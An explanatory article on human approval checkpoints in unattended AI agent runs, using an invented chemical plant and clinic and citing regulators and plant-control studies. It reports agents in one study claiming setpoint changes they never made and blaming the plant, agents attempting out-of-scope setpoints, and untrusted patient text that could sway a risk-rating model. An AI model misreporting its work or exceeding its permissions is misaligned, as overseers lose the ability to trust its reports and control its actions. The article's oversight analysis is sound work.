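# Human approval checkpoints in unattended AI agent runs

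## What an approval checkpoint is and how an unattended run reaches one

An approval checkpoint is a point in a task that an AI agent cannot pass until an authorised person approves its next action. Organisations put checkpoints before the few actions that could hurt someone, cost a lot of money or be hard to undo, and let the agent do the rest alone. The principle is much older than AI. Many firms, for example, require a second signature on a large payment. It is harder to apply to agents because many now run overnight, while the person who must approve their actions is asleep.

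### The basic terms

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that an agent usually has a language model that plans, a set of instructions, a memory, and tools that let it search a database, write to a file or control a device. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works: the agent takes in the current state, retrieves what it needs, plans, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again.

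A checkpoint belongs in the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs this loop and enforces the permissions. An instruction to the agent such as "ask before you change anything" is not a checkpoint, because language models sometimes fail to follow their instructions. For higher-risk actions, IMDA likewise prefers fixed rules in the system to wording in the prompt. It distinguishes what an agent can do (its action-space) from how far it decides for itself (its autonomy). A checkpoint removes autonomy at one point without changing the action-space. The agent still has the tool but cannot use it without a person's approval.

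An unattended run is an agent's work session that a schedule or event starts and no person watches. AI companies such as Anthropic offer such runs as a product. Some runs have no checkpoint. OpenAI's *Automations* describes a coding tool in which scheduled runs, by default, proceed without asking for approval if company policy permits it. Only the limits on their access restrain them.

A consequential action is one whose error would be costly, dangerous or hard to undo. Reading last month's temperature log is not a consequential action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, gives the examples of restarting a safety-critical industrial process and permanently blocking a bank account. IMDA adds final decisions in healthcare. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from five countries advised keeping human approval for high-impact actions,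 according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

### A plant and a clinic

Two invented cases make the procedure concrete.

| | Plant agent | Clinic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 01:00 every night | 22:00 on working days |
| Reads | Sensor history, alarms, maintenance records | Renewal requests, medication lists, test results |
| Usual output | 6 proposals a night | 40 proposals a night |
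| Must wait for approval | Changing a setpoint; releasing a maintenance order | Sending a prescription to the pharmacy |
| Approver | Shift supervisor, from 06:00 | Prescribing clinician, from 08:00 |

At the chemical plant, a setpoint is a target, such as a temperature or a flow, that automatic controllers hold. The agent never operates the valves directly. Tonight it has found that deposits are slowly clogging a heat exchanger, which cools one of the reactors. At the clinic, one of the agent's forty requests is from a patient who takes 10 mg of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, every day and has nine tablets left.

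The plant case is a little ahead of common practice. Most industrial agents today coordinate work and recommend actions, as TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* points out. But in October 2026, Schneider Electric, Nvidia and HPE announced agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while staff keep control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*.

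### The seven stages of a run

A run with a checkpoint goes through a trigger, preparation, automated checks, a proposal, a halt, a human decision, and execution with a record.

The trigger authorises only the start of the work. Anthropic states in its documentation that a prompt a user stored in advance cannot count as consent to actions during the run. The engineer who scheduled the plant agent for 01:00 has therefore not approved any action it proposes at 02:00.

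During preparation the agent reads, compares and drafts, but changes nothing outside its own workspace. The plant agent reviews three weeks of readings and recognises the clogging because the reactor's cooling valve has gradually opened from 55% to 80% while production stayed constant. The clinic agent collects the patient's current dose and latest blood-pressure reading, along with the latest kidney test because lisinopril can affect the kidneys.

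Next, a proposal must pass automated checks by rule, by simulation or by a second model before a person sees it. A rule at the plant might reject any setpoint outside a permitted range, and a rule at the clinic might reject any renewal whose dose differs from the medication list. Such rules catch plain mistakes and save the approver time, but they miss other mistakes. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case similar to the clogged exchanger, in which a temperature setpoint can be a valid number but out of reach because the cooling is already working at full capacity. The remedy may be to make less product. A range check can't determine how much less, so someone who knows the day's orders has to decide.

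The approver receives a proposal that states the exact action and the evidence for it. The plant agent proposes to lower the reactor's feed from 12.0 to 11.4 tonnes an hour at 06:30, and attaches the valve readings. In a separate proposal, it asks to release a maintenance order for cleaning the exchanger on Thursday, three weeks early. The clinic agent proposes ninety 10 mg tablets of lisinopril, one a day, from the patient's usual pharmacy. According to a lecture on authorisation at the University of Texas at Austin, the approval has to apply to the exact effect that the person weighed, so the person needs to see the target, the values, the timing and the conditions that must hold. Approving a proposal as vague as "Fix the cooling problem" would leave the agent free to do almost anything.

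The harness then halts the run, withholds the action, saves the run's state and puts the proposal in the approval queue. Under the rule in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, approval lets the run continue, rejection ends it, and if no answer comes in time, the run either ends or stays on hold. IMDA also recommends refusing the action by default when the human supervisors can't be reached. That default is right for most actions, but it can cause harm. The reactor keeps running at its old feed rate while the exchanger clogs further, and a patient with nine tablets left can run out if the clinician is away for a fortnight.

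The human approver can approve, reject or change the proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that the major agent platforms are converging on a pattern in which the agent pauses, presents structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Suppose the supervisor raises the proposed 11.4 tonnes to 11.7 because a tanker has to leave full at noon, a fact the agent had no access to. The new figure is in effect a new proposal, so it should go through the automated checks again before the agent acts on it.

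After approval, the harness should carry out exactly what was approved, but it first confirms that the facts still hold, a step known as revalidation. If the cooling valve has moved from 80% to 95% open since 02:00, the supervisor has approved a remedy for a milder problem. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes software at a real industrial air-drying plant that writes the new value, reads it back from the equipment, and records the command whether the safety rules accepted or refused it. For the human decision, Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, the operation and the decision. An investigator needs both records to tell whether the approval was bad or the software carried out a good approval wrongly.

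### Safeguards that are easy to confuse with a checkpoint

A quick way to recognise a checkpoint is to consider what happens if no person does anything. At a checkpoint, the action does not happen, even though the agent could have carried it out.

Advice fails the second half of that test. An advisory agent would display 11.4 tonnes, and the supervisor would type it into the control system. An agent with a checkpoint can make the change itself, so a software fault can let through a change that nobody saw. The same fault in an advisory agent produces at worst a bad suggestion. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, make a similar distinction in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which they published with seven partner agencies in December 2025. They say operators can feed a passive AI system's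 recommendations into the plant's existing procedure for changes. They urge caution with active systems that influence control directly, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and suggest adding points where a person must step in. Advice and checkpoints are easy to confuse in a clinic. A clinician who writes the prescription after reading the agent's summary has taken advice, but a clinician whose signature sends the agent's own draft to the pharmacy is working at a checkpoint.

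In review after the event, the agent acts first and a person checks its work later. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the network supplier Extreme Networks describes a scenario in which an agent repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. and a person reads the log in the morning. In a second version, the agent also makes three further changes, broader than anyone intended, and the log does not show them. This may be an acceptable risk for a network setting that an engineer can restore in a minute, but a later review cannot undo a wrong dose that a patient has already taken.

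With an emergency stop, the action goes ahead unless a person intervenes. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this ability to interrupt as a separate principle from human oversight. A stop button is of little use at 02:00, when the control room is empty, but it is useful after approval, when the supervisor sees the reactor temperature climbing at 06:40 and wants the agent to stop at once. To do that, the button has to work outside the agent's own software.

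A plant's independent safety system, called a safety instrumented system, shuts the process down without human approval when a measurement passes a fixed limit. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and the shutdown, called a trip, often happens within seconds, too quickly for a supervisor to answer an approval request. The system doesn't evaluate whether a proposed action is sensible, and it reacts only when the process is already close to danger. *OperAItor* (2026), which studies agents that respond to faults in chemical plants, mentions that an agent may identify a fault correctly and still recommend a remedy that brings the trip on sooner. The trip protects the people on site, but the plant still loses production. An approval checkpoint gives someone the chance to reject the remedy and avoid that loss.

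CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. It seems to follow that an agent should have no write access to the safety system, even with approval. The clinic has no equivalent of the trip. A pharmacist may query a wrong dose, but that is a second human review, which may miss the error.

### What a halt buys and what it costs

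Each halt buys a chance to catch an error, and the organisation pays for it in delay and attention. In its simplest form, a halt is worth having when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, *d* the chance that the approver notices, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the halt. Take invented figures for the plant. One proposal in fifty is wrong, a wrong one costs €20,000, and the supervisor catches half of them, so the halt saves 0.02 × 0.5 × €20,000 = €200 on average. A proposal that is ready at 02:00 waits four hours for the supervisor. If each hour of delay costs €30, and ten minutes of the supervisor's attention cost €15, the halt costs €135 and pays for itself. With a supervisor in a hurry, who catches only one wrong proposal in five, the saving falls to €80 and the halt loses money. (The sum ignores good proposals that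 the supervisor wrongly rejects; counting them would make the halt look worse.)

The term *d* is awkward because it depends on the number of halts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes two opposing risks, that people who face too many requests start to approve by reflex and that too few requests allow irreversible damage. AWS similarly says that sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamping, while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy unbounded. AWS offers this as engineering advice and gives no figures for how quickly attention fades. If this is even roughly right, though, each extra checkpoint lowers *d* at all the others, an effect that its own *c* does not include.

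When a run is unattended, approvals take longer and the reviewer has less context and time for each one. A user who works alongside an agent during the day can answer a request in seconds and has seen the work that led up to it. A renewal that the clinic agent finishes at 22:30 waits nine and a half hours, or longer if the clinician is ill and the clinic has named no substitute. AWS lists approval procedures without a time limit or a substitute among the common mistakes. When the clinician logs in at 08:00, forty proposals are waiting, and the clinician hasn't seen the agent prepare any of them. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 80 minutes, but the first patient is due at 08:30. At thirty seconds each, the clinician would finish in 20 minutes but have very little time to open any patient's kidney test.

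## Choosing which actions must wait for approval

A clinician with forty renewals to read before 08:30 would examine each one better if there were fewer. An organisation can shorten the queue by deciding which kinds of action need a person's approval. It has to decide this before the run starts, because nobody is there at 02:00 to judge a doubtful case.

### Forbid, release or hold

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sets out an order for the rules. The harness compares each action with a list of forbidden actions, then with a list of actions it may release automatically, and sends everything else to a person. The order matters. If an action matches both lists, the harness blocks it, and if it matches neither, it waits. A gap in the lists therefore usually costs time and seldom lets something dangerous through. For the two invented agents, the lists might look like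 this:

| | Plant agent | Clinic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Writing to the safety system; switching off an alarm | Starting a new drug; prescribing an opioid |
| Release | Reading data; reordering gaskets within stock limits | Reading records; drafting a renewal |
| Hold | Changing a setpoint; releasing a maintenance order | Sending a prescription to the pharmacy |

Fixed rules should decide which actions need approval. AWS warns against leaving this decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because that material could lead the model to rate a request as low-risk. For example, a patient's message might include the sentence "this is routine and needs no review". AWS accepts a model's rating as an extra input if a fixed rule checks it again. The rules can also depend on circumstances such as the time of day or the number of recent requests. A tenth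 setpoint change in one hour deserves a person's attention even if each change is small.

Actions can also go ahead automatically under a standing approval, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of action once and later matching actions need no further review. The reviewer therefore judges the action when granting permission, perhaps months before the agent uses it. AWS advises limiting each grant to a specific command, range of values or resource, and keeping it easy to revoke. A supervisor could safely let the plant agent reorder up to twenty gaskets of one type a month, but permission to "order parts" would remove human oversight from a whole class of purchases.

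Held actions can get different levels of review. AWS suggests a single reviewer for low-risk changes and allows for several reviewers, or confirmation through a separate channel, when an action moves money, deletes data or sends something outside the company. *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026) proposes an intermediate zone for factories, where the agent pauses briefly for a quick confirmation. This works on a day shift, but at 02:00 nobody is available to confirm quickly, so the pause lasts as long as a full review would.

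### The criteria

An action is reversible if someone can notice it and undo it before it does much harm. A supervisor can restore a reactor's temperature setpoint in a minute, but the product made at the wrong temperature before anyone noticed is still spoiled. A clinic can cancel a wrong prescription only until the patient collects it.

The worst plausible result of an action matters more than the usual one when judging the size of the harm. A wrong setpoint for the office heating makes people uncomfortable, while a wrong one for the reactor can damage equipment or injure someone. At the clinic, nobody can unsend a mistaken appointment reminder, but that alone is no reason to hold it, since a phone call can correct the mistake. Too much lisinopril can cause dangerously low blood pressure, so a renewal waits for approval even though most renewals are correct.

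Novelty is how much a case differs from those the agent has handled well before. The harness can estimate it roughly by checking its log for earlier approvals of the same kind of action, on the same equipment and within the same range. A familiar action can still be novel when the circumstances change, such as lowering the feed on the first night with a new catalyst, or renewing lisinopril for a patient who has just come home from hospital with damaged kidneys.

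Uncertainty depends on the evidence in each case. Two thermometers on the reactor may differ by six degrees, or the clinic's medication list may show 10 mg while a hospital letter shows 20 mg. A fixed rule can detect both conflicts. The agent's estimate of its own confidence is less reliable, and Panigrahi recommends checking whether the cases a system marks as uncertain are the ones people later have to correct.

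Whether an action has effects outside the organisation matters because the organisation can't undo those effects alone. The plant can delete a draft purchase order for a pump, but once the supplier has the order, cancelling it depends on the supplier. The clinic can correct a note in its own records far more easily than one it has sent to another hospital.

Reversible actions are harder to classify when delaying them could cause harm. Suppose the plant's cooling valve reaches 95% open at 02:00. A small cut in feed is easy to reverse, and an unnecessary one loses only some production, but waiting until 06:00 could cause the reactor to trip. The supervisor could grant standing approval for cuts of up to 0.3 tonnes an hour whenever the valve is more than 90% open, and keep larger changes on hold. Standing approval wouldn't work for the clinic's prescriptions. If a patient runs out of tablets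 on Friday evening, the agent shouldn't automatically issue a three-day supply, because it has no licence to prescribe and the patient can't reverse taking a tablet. The agent needs a way to reach the clinician on call.

### When a halt is worth its cost

The criteria can pull in different directions, and a break-even rule puts them on one scale. It is the earlier inequality with the cost of the halt split in two, *c* for the review and *D* for the delay. As before, *p* is the chance of an error, *d* the chance that the approver catches it and *L* the loss if nobody does. Without a halt, the expected loss is *pL*. With a halt, the errors that the approver misses still cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, and the organisation also pays *c* + *D*. Holding the action is cheaper when

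$$pL > p(1-d)L + c + D$$

Subtracting the loss from missed errors from both sides leaves

$$p \times d \times L > c + D$$

Novelty and uncertainty raise *p*. Greater harm raises *L*. Irreversibility and reach outside the organisation also raise *L*, because both make the damage harder to limit afterwards. Urgency raises *D*.

Suppose that one action in two hundred is wrong (*p* = 0.5%), that a wrong action costs $20,000, and that each halt for approval costs $20 ($5 for the review and $15 for the delay). An approver who catches 60% of errors saves an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $60 per halt, which is more than the halt costs. If the approver catches only 10%, the average saving falls to $10 and the halt loses money. The break-even catch rate is 20%.

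The $10 result doesn't necessarily justify automatic release, because the inequality only compares holding an action with releasing it, and forbidding the action is sometimes better than either. Without a halt, each of these actions still has an expected loss of $100. If a correct action is worth only $50 to the organisation, the agent shouldn't take it. If it is worth $500, a review that catches more errors may be the better investment.

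The result also depends on whose losses go into *L*. Suppose a wrong renewal costs the clinic $500 in follow-up work and the patient $20,000 in treatment and lost earnings. If the clinic counts only its own loss, a halt with a 60% catch rate saves $1.50 and looks like a waste. If it also counts the patient's loss, the halt saves $61.50. The people who set the threshold often pay for the review but bear little of the harm, so they have a reason to leave out the patient's loss.

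Averages are unreliable for rare disasters. The plant has never had a reactor explosion, so *p* is a guess, and a small change in it can reverse the answer. Errors can also occur together. If the clinic's medication list is out of date, many of the forty renewals may be wrong on the same morning, but the formula treats each one separately. For both reasons, it is safer to forbid the most dangerous actions or hold them for approval, whatever the result of the formula. Where the law requires a person to make the decision, the formula doesn't apply.

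### Binding duties

US drug manufacturing has some of the clearest approval duties already in force. Federal rules require a manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject the procedures and specifications that affect its drugs. On 2 April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic products that had relied on an AI agent. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, reports that the company had not validated its manufacturing process before distributing its products, and explained that the agent had never told it to. According to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, the FDA replied that if the company resumes production and uses AI to support compliance, an authorised member of the quality unit must review and approve all the agent's results and recommendations.

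A warning letter addresses one company, but the acting director of the FDA's drug centre has since applied the same position to manufacturers in general, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). The FDA has not explained how thorough the review must be, or whether a well-validated tool would need less of it, according to the article. Read literally, the position rules out automatic release in a medicines plant's quality work.

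US federal law also requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner for prescription drugs, and state law determines who may write one. For controlled drugs such as opioids, federal rules require the prescriber to sign electronic prescriptions with two-factor authentication. A clinic must therefore check its state's current law before it lets an agent send anything to a pharmacy, even if a break-even calculation favours letting the agent act without approval.

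The US rules on clinical decision software determine when such software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some of it in 2016. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions for exemption, including that the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional and must let that person independently review the basis for them instead of relying mainly on the software. The statute is binding, while FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets it. According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether independent review is possible.

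None of this requires a clinic to install an approval checkpoint, and installing one doesn't guarantee the exemption. An agent that sends prescriptions does more than recommend, so its developer can't assume the exemption for recommendations also covers sending prescriptions.

The European Union's AI Act is in force, but its rules for high-risk systems, including the stop button requirement described earlier, do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

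Even then, the Act will not require a person to approve every consequential action. The current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It requires human confirmation before anyone acts only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm the match, with possible exceptions for police and border work. A hospital or factory could therefore comply with Article 14 through monitoring and a stop button, without a checkpoint, if that oversight was proportionate to the risk.

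Article 14 also obliges providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers because the bias also arises from the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. For example, a warning on the clinician's screen would still leave only thirty seconds for each renewal.

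The July amendments also clarify which industrial AI counts as a safety component, and so may be high-risk. AI used only to optimise performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Even if the plant agent's owner bought it to increase output, it could still count, because a wrong feed rate could overheat the reactor. Machinery now follows a separate route, under which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

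### Advice and draft rules

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC advised keeping a person involved when AI controls a plant, but the advice is voluntary. They note that plants typically use language models on the business side, perhaps on data exported from the control network, and they prefer designs in which an AI system has no permanent access back into that network. The plant agent's maintenance orders match this arrangement fairly well, but its setpoint changes don't, which is a good reason to hold those changes for approval even without a requirement.

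The draft *Annex 22*, published for consultation by the European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, would bar language models from any use in medicines manufacturing that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Human approval would not be enough for those uses, so the actions belong on the forbidden list. In less critical uses, qualified staff would have to ensure the model's outputs are suitable.

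This may change. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, is reconsidering the exclusion of language models. EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected a final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the text was still a draft on 4 November.

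One idea in the draft is useful whether or not the exclusion is kept. If a company tests a model less because a person will check its output, the company must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. The company therefore has to show that the human review works.

### How sorting goes wrong

Many thresholds are first set by intuition. A company might require approval for any action that could cost over $1,000 because $1,000 is a round number. With the figures used above, holding a familiar action at that threshold saves 0.005 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $3 and costs $20, so the threshold is too strict for that action. It is too loose for an unfamiliar action with a 5% chance of error and a possible loss of $800, which the rule allows without approval even though holding it would save 0.05 × 0.6 × $800 = $24.

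Panigrahi, who co-founded a software company that sells to manufacturers, argues that the people who run the process should set these limits, rather than the suppliers and IT departments that usually do. They know how much harm a false alarm or a missed one could do on a particular line. The argument is sensible, but Panigrahi doesn't compare plants that tried both approaches, and experienced operators can disagree about what is risky.

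An agent can also reach a harmful result through steps that each look harmless. Suppose the plant allows any feed change of up to 0.1 tonnes an hour without approval. Six such changes can take the feed from 12.0 to 11.4, a cut that would have needed the supervisor's approval if the agent had proposed it all at once. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to avoid the checkpoint, since it may make a small correction, see that the valve is still too far open, and make another. The harness can prevent this by measuring every change from the last value a person approved.

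Different kinds of action can also be dangerous in combination. If the clinic lets the agent edit its medication list without approval because edits are reversible, the agent could mistakenly change a dose from 10 mg to 20 mg and then propose a renewal for 20 mg. The automated check would find that the renewal matches the list, so the clinician would see no warning. Edits to any record that a later check relies on should therefore wait for approval too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends further limits outside the agent, such as caps on spending or requests, to contain the damage when the sorting of actions misses a dangerous combination.

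Categories also go out of date. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing problems and sent each rating to the quality team for approval. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and the company then used it at a packaging site. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated problems as low or medium risk, including some that were high-risk. The team approved the ratings because each one looked plausible, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site.

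The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't trained on. The same approach suits the lists of forbidden, released and held actions. A new model, product or group of patients can suddenly change *p*, so each should prompt a review of the lists, in addition to the periodic reviews that AWS recommends. The plant can move an action from release to hold the same day, but moving one from hold to release needs stronger evidence because it removes a checkpoint.

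## Preparing and checking proposed actions in industrial plants

While the plant agent's request to cut the reactor's feed waits four hours for the shift supervisor's approval, software can test the proposal and catch mistakes that the supervisor would otherwise have to notice.

### Where a proposal enters the control system

Process plants usually have several layers of control. Regulatory controllers continuously hold each measurement at its target. If a reactor gets slightly too warm, its temperature controller opens the cooling valve a little further. Operators work one layer up, in supervisory control, where they choose the setpoints, set the production rate and start spare equipment. The plant's independent safety system overrides both layers.

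An agent's proposals belong in the supervisory layer. In *OperAItor*'s simulated plant, for example, the agent can change setpoints and the production rate, start a standby pump or request emergency cooling, but it can't retune a controller or bypass a safety trip. The safety system may then override the agent's command, and the pump or valve that receives it may be broken. If a damaged vent valve opens only to 20%, an order to open it fully can pass every check and still have no effect.

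The clogged heat exchanger needs a supervisory decision because the temperature controller can only open the cooling valve further, and the valve is approaching its limit.

### What each check catches and misses

The simplest check confirms only that the control system could carry out the command: the setpoint exists, the format is right and the value lies within the permitted range. It would catch a request to set the feed to 114 tonnes an hour instead of 11.4, but not a bad command whose value is within range. In one *OperAItor* scenario, an agent lowered the level setpoint of a leaking drum, which made the controller draw out even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, whereas it would have run for about 36 minutes without the agent.

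At the air-drying plant in *Narrow and Deep*, the software checks whether the agent may change that setpoint in this run, whether the new value is in range and whether a person has changed anything recently. It then limits the size of each step and the total change, and enforces a waiting time between changes. In 14 live runs, it refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for setpoints the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one exceeded the limit on step size.

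The researchers had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they were allowed to change, so the 25 refusals were not averted accidents. Eleven of the refused commands tried to adjust the chilled water, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the air temperature. An agent that understands a plant will try whatever is connected to its goal, so an engineer has to set limits outside the agent, even though those limits also block sensible actions.

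*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of gates for AI advice in plants. The gates require a complete record, valid evidence, a correct account of the hazard, and an action that the agent's authority and the plant's procedures allow. A proposal that fails any gate is rejected, however well it does on the others. The framework has three levels of authority. The middle one matches an approval checkpoint, because the agent may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. The agent's authority can shrink during a run, for instance if a sensor becomes unreliable, but the agent can't expand it by arguing that the situation requires more.

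For the feed cut, the agent might have to cite the cooling-valve readings, name overheating as the hazard and show that it had checked the cooling-water pressure. The pressure check matters because low water pressure can also make the valve open further, and then cleaning the exchanger would not fix the problem. Misra and colleagues also count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions, so an agent with poor evidence can propose one of these instead of guessing.

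The evidence has to come from the plant's data system, not the agent's own account. In at least four of the 14 live runs in *Narrow and Deep*, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for over three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the equipment. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it blamed the plant. A supervisor who read only that agent's summary would have approved the next step based on changes the agent never made.

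Rules about evidence and procedure can't show what an action will do, and their quality depends on the people who write them. *OperAItor* tested gates that apply such rules on 20 prepared bad proposals. The gates blocked 12, including attempts to bypass a safety function and requests for emergency cooling without the required evidence.

Simulation addresses the physical effect. The software copies the plant's current state into a process model, often called a digital twin, and runs it forward with the proposed action and again without it. *OperAItor* measures how close each run comes to a safety trip with a margin. For an upper limit, it is

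$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{normal}}}$$

where *s* is the predicted measurement, *s*<sub>normal</sub> its usual value and *L* the limit at which the safety system acts. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the trip. One of the study's checks rejects an action if the simulation crosses a limit within 30 minutes, or if the lowest margin is more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action.

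Suppose a reactor normally runs at 80 °C and trips at 100 °C. If the temperature would peak at 88 °C with no action, the lowest margin is 0.6. A proposal that would let it peak at 93 °C has a lowest margin of 0.35, so the check rejects it even though the reactor would not trip. The comparison with doing nothing matters because a plant in trouble may approach its limits whatever the agent does, and an action that slows the approach is still worth taking.

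A simulation can catch side effects in equipment the agent hadn't considered, but only if they appear within the simulated period. Thirty minutes is too short for the heat exchanger, which has been clogging for three weeks. The plant would have to simulate at least the day's production to compare rates of 11.4 and 11.7 tonnes an hour. In Misra and colleagues' design, the plant's profile or the evaluator's settings fix the minimum period, so an agent can't shorten it to hide a delayed effect.

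The remaining option is to have a second language model review the proposal. This judge needs no process model and can read material that is hard to turn into rules. For example, it might detect from a handwritten shift note that the exchanger's bypass valve was left open. But it works only from a description of the plant, and it may repeat the agent's mistake if both are the same model.

Most systems return a rejected proposal to the agent with the reasons and let it try again. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested this by having a model find a permitted route from a fault back to normal operation in 180 randomly generated diagrams of plant states. GPT-4o found one within five retries every time. In their design, an agent that uses up its attempts hands over to a cautious fallback or a human operator. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a similar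 design that checks plans against interlocks, operating limits and process physics, and uses a safe fallback if no plan passes.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence that a proposed action is sound when the agent has had several attempts, because it may have found wording that satisfies the rules without finding a better action. The supervisor should therefore be able to see what the checks rejected.

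### The OperAItor experiments

*OperAItor* compares these methods on the same simulated plant, which turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight regulatory control loops, 22 alarms and 11 safety interlocks, six of which stop the plant. The researchers wrote 20 fault scenarios, half with one fault and half with two or three. The faults include failed pumps, a stuck heater, a pressure sensor that gives wrong readings, a leaking drum and a loss of cooling in the condenser.

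When something goes wrong, the software ranks the likely faults and retrieves facts about the equipment involved. A language model then proposes up to three commands, all of which must be executable. The system then either sends them straight to the plant or applies one of four further checks: a judge that uses the same model, a digital twin, the rules on evidence and authority, or those rules plus a simulation. The agent gets up to four attempts per decision.

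The researchers ran four small models in an event-driven set-up, where an alarm or other sign of a new fault prompted a decision. They also ran GPT-5 nano in a set-up that let it act again every five minutes while the fault lasted. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with an agent.

| Model | No further check | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules plus simulation |
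|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the event-driven set-up, validated agents that used the three larger models cut the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. But without further checks, the same models had only 7 stops, so nearly all of the improvement came from having an agent that could take actions such as starting a spare pump. The checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes. When a hydrogen vent was failing in one scenario, it kept cutting production and changing the pressure setpoint until a drum elsewhere in the plant ran low and tripped the safety system. The action selected using the digital twin kept the plant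 running. Repeated decisions probably give an agent more chances to do damage, although the two set-ups also differed in how they diagnosed faults and explained rejections.

For Llama, the smallest model, the rules cut plant stops from 13 to 7, while the judge raised them to 15. The judge was also Llama and had no way to calculate what an action would do. In the five-minute set-up, GPT-5 nano's judge approved some harmful actions and rejected some useful ones. If the judge rejected every attempt, the system did nothing, which usually stopped the plant. The same problems probably explain Llama's result, but the experiment doesn't isolate them. A more capable judge might do better, and GPT-5 nano's judge did slightly reduce stops in the event-driven set-up.

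The rules may also have done more than block bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama took no action when it had no further check, but with the rules it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. This could account for four of the six stops that the rules avoided, and a filter that only blocks bad actions can't make an idle agent act. The researchers suggest that filling in a structured record and getting specific feedback may have helped the model reach a usable command. Two of the people who developed the rules also wrote the study, so a test by another group would be valuable.

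In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its safety limits. The agent should escalate in these cases. A checkpoint that counts only rejected actions would not detect an agent that keeps proposing harmless but useless actions instead.

Without an agent, the study's 20 scenarios cost $399,000 more than fault-free operation. Validated agents with the three larger models saved $209,000 to $265,000 of that. But $360,000 of the loss comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 for each stop, so the savings mostly reflect how many stops the agents prevented. The researchers ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

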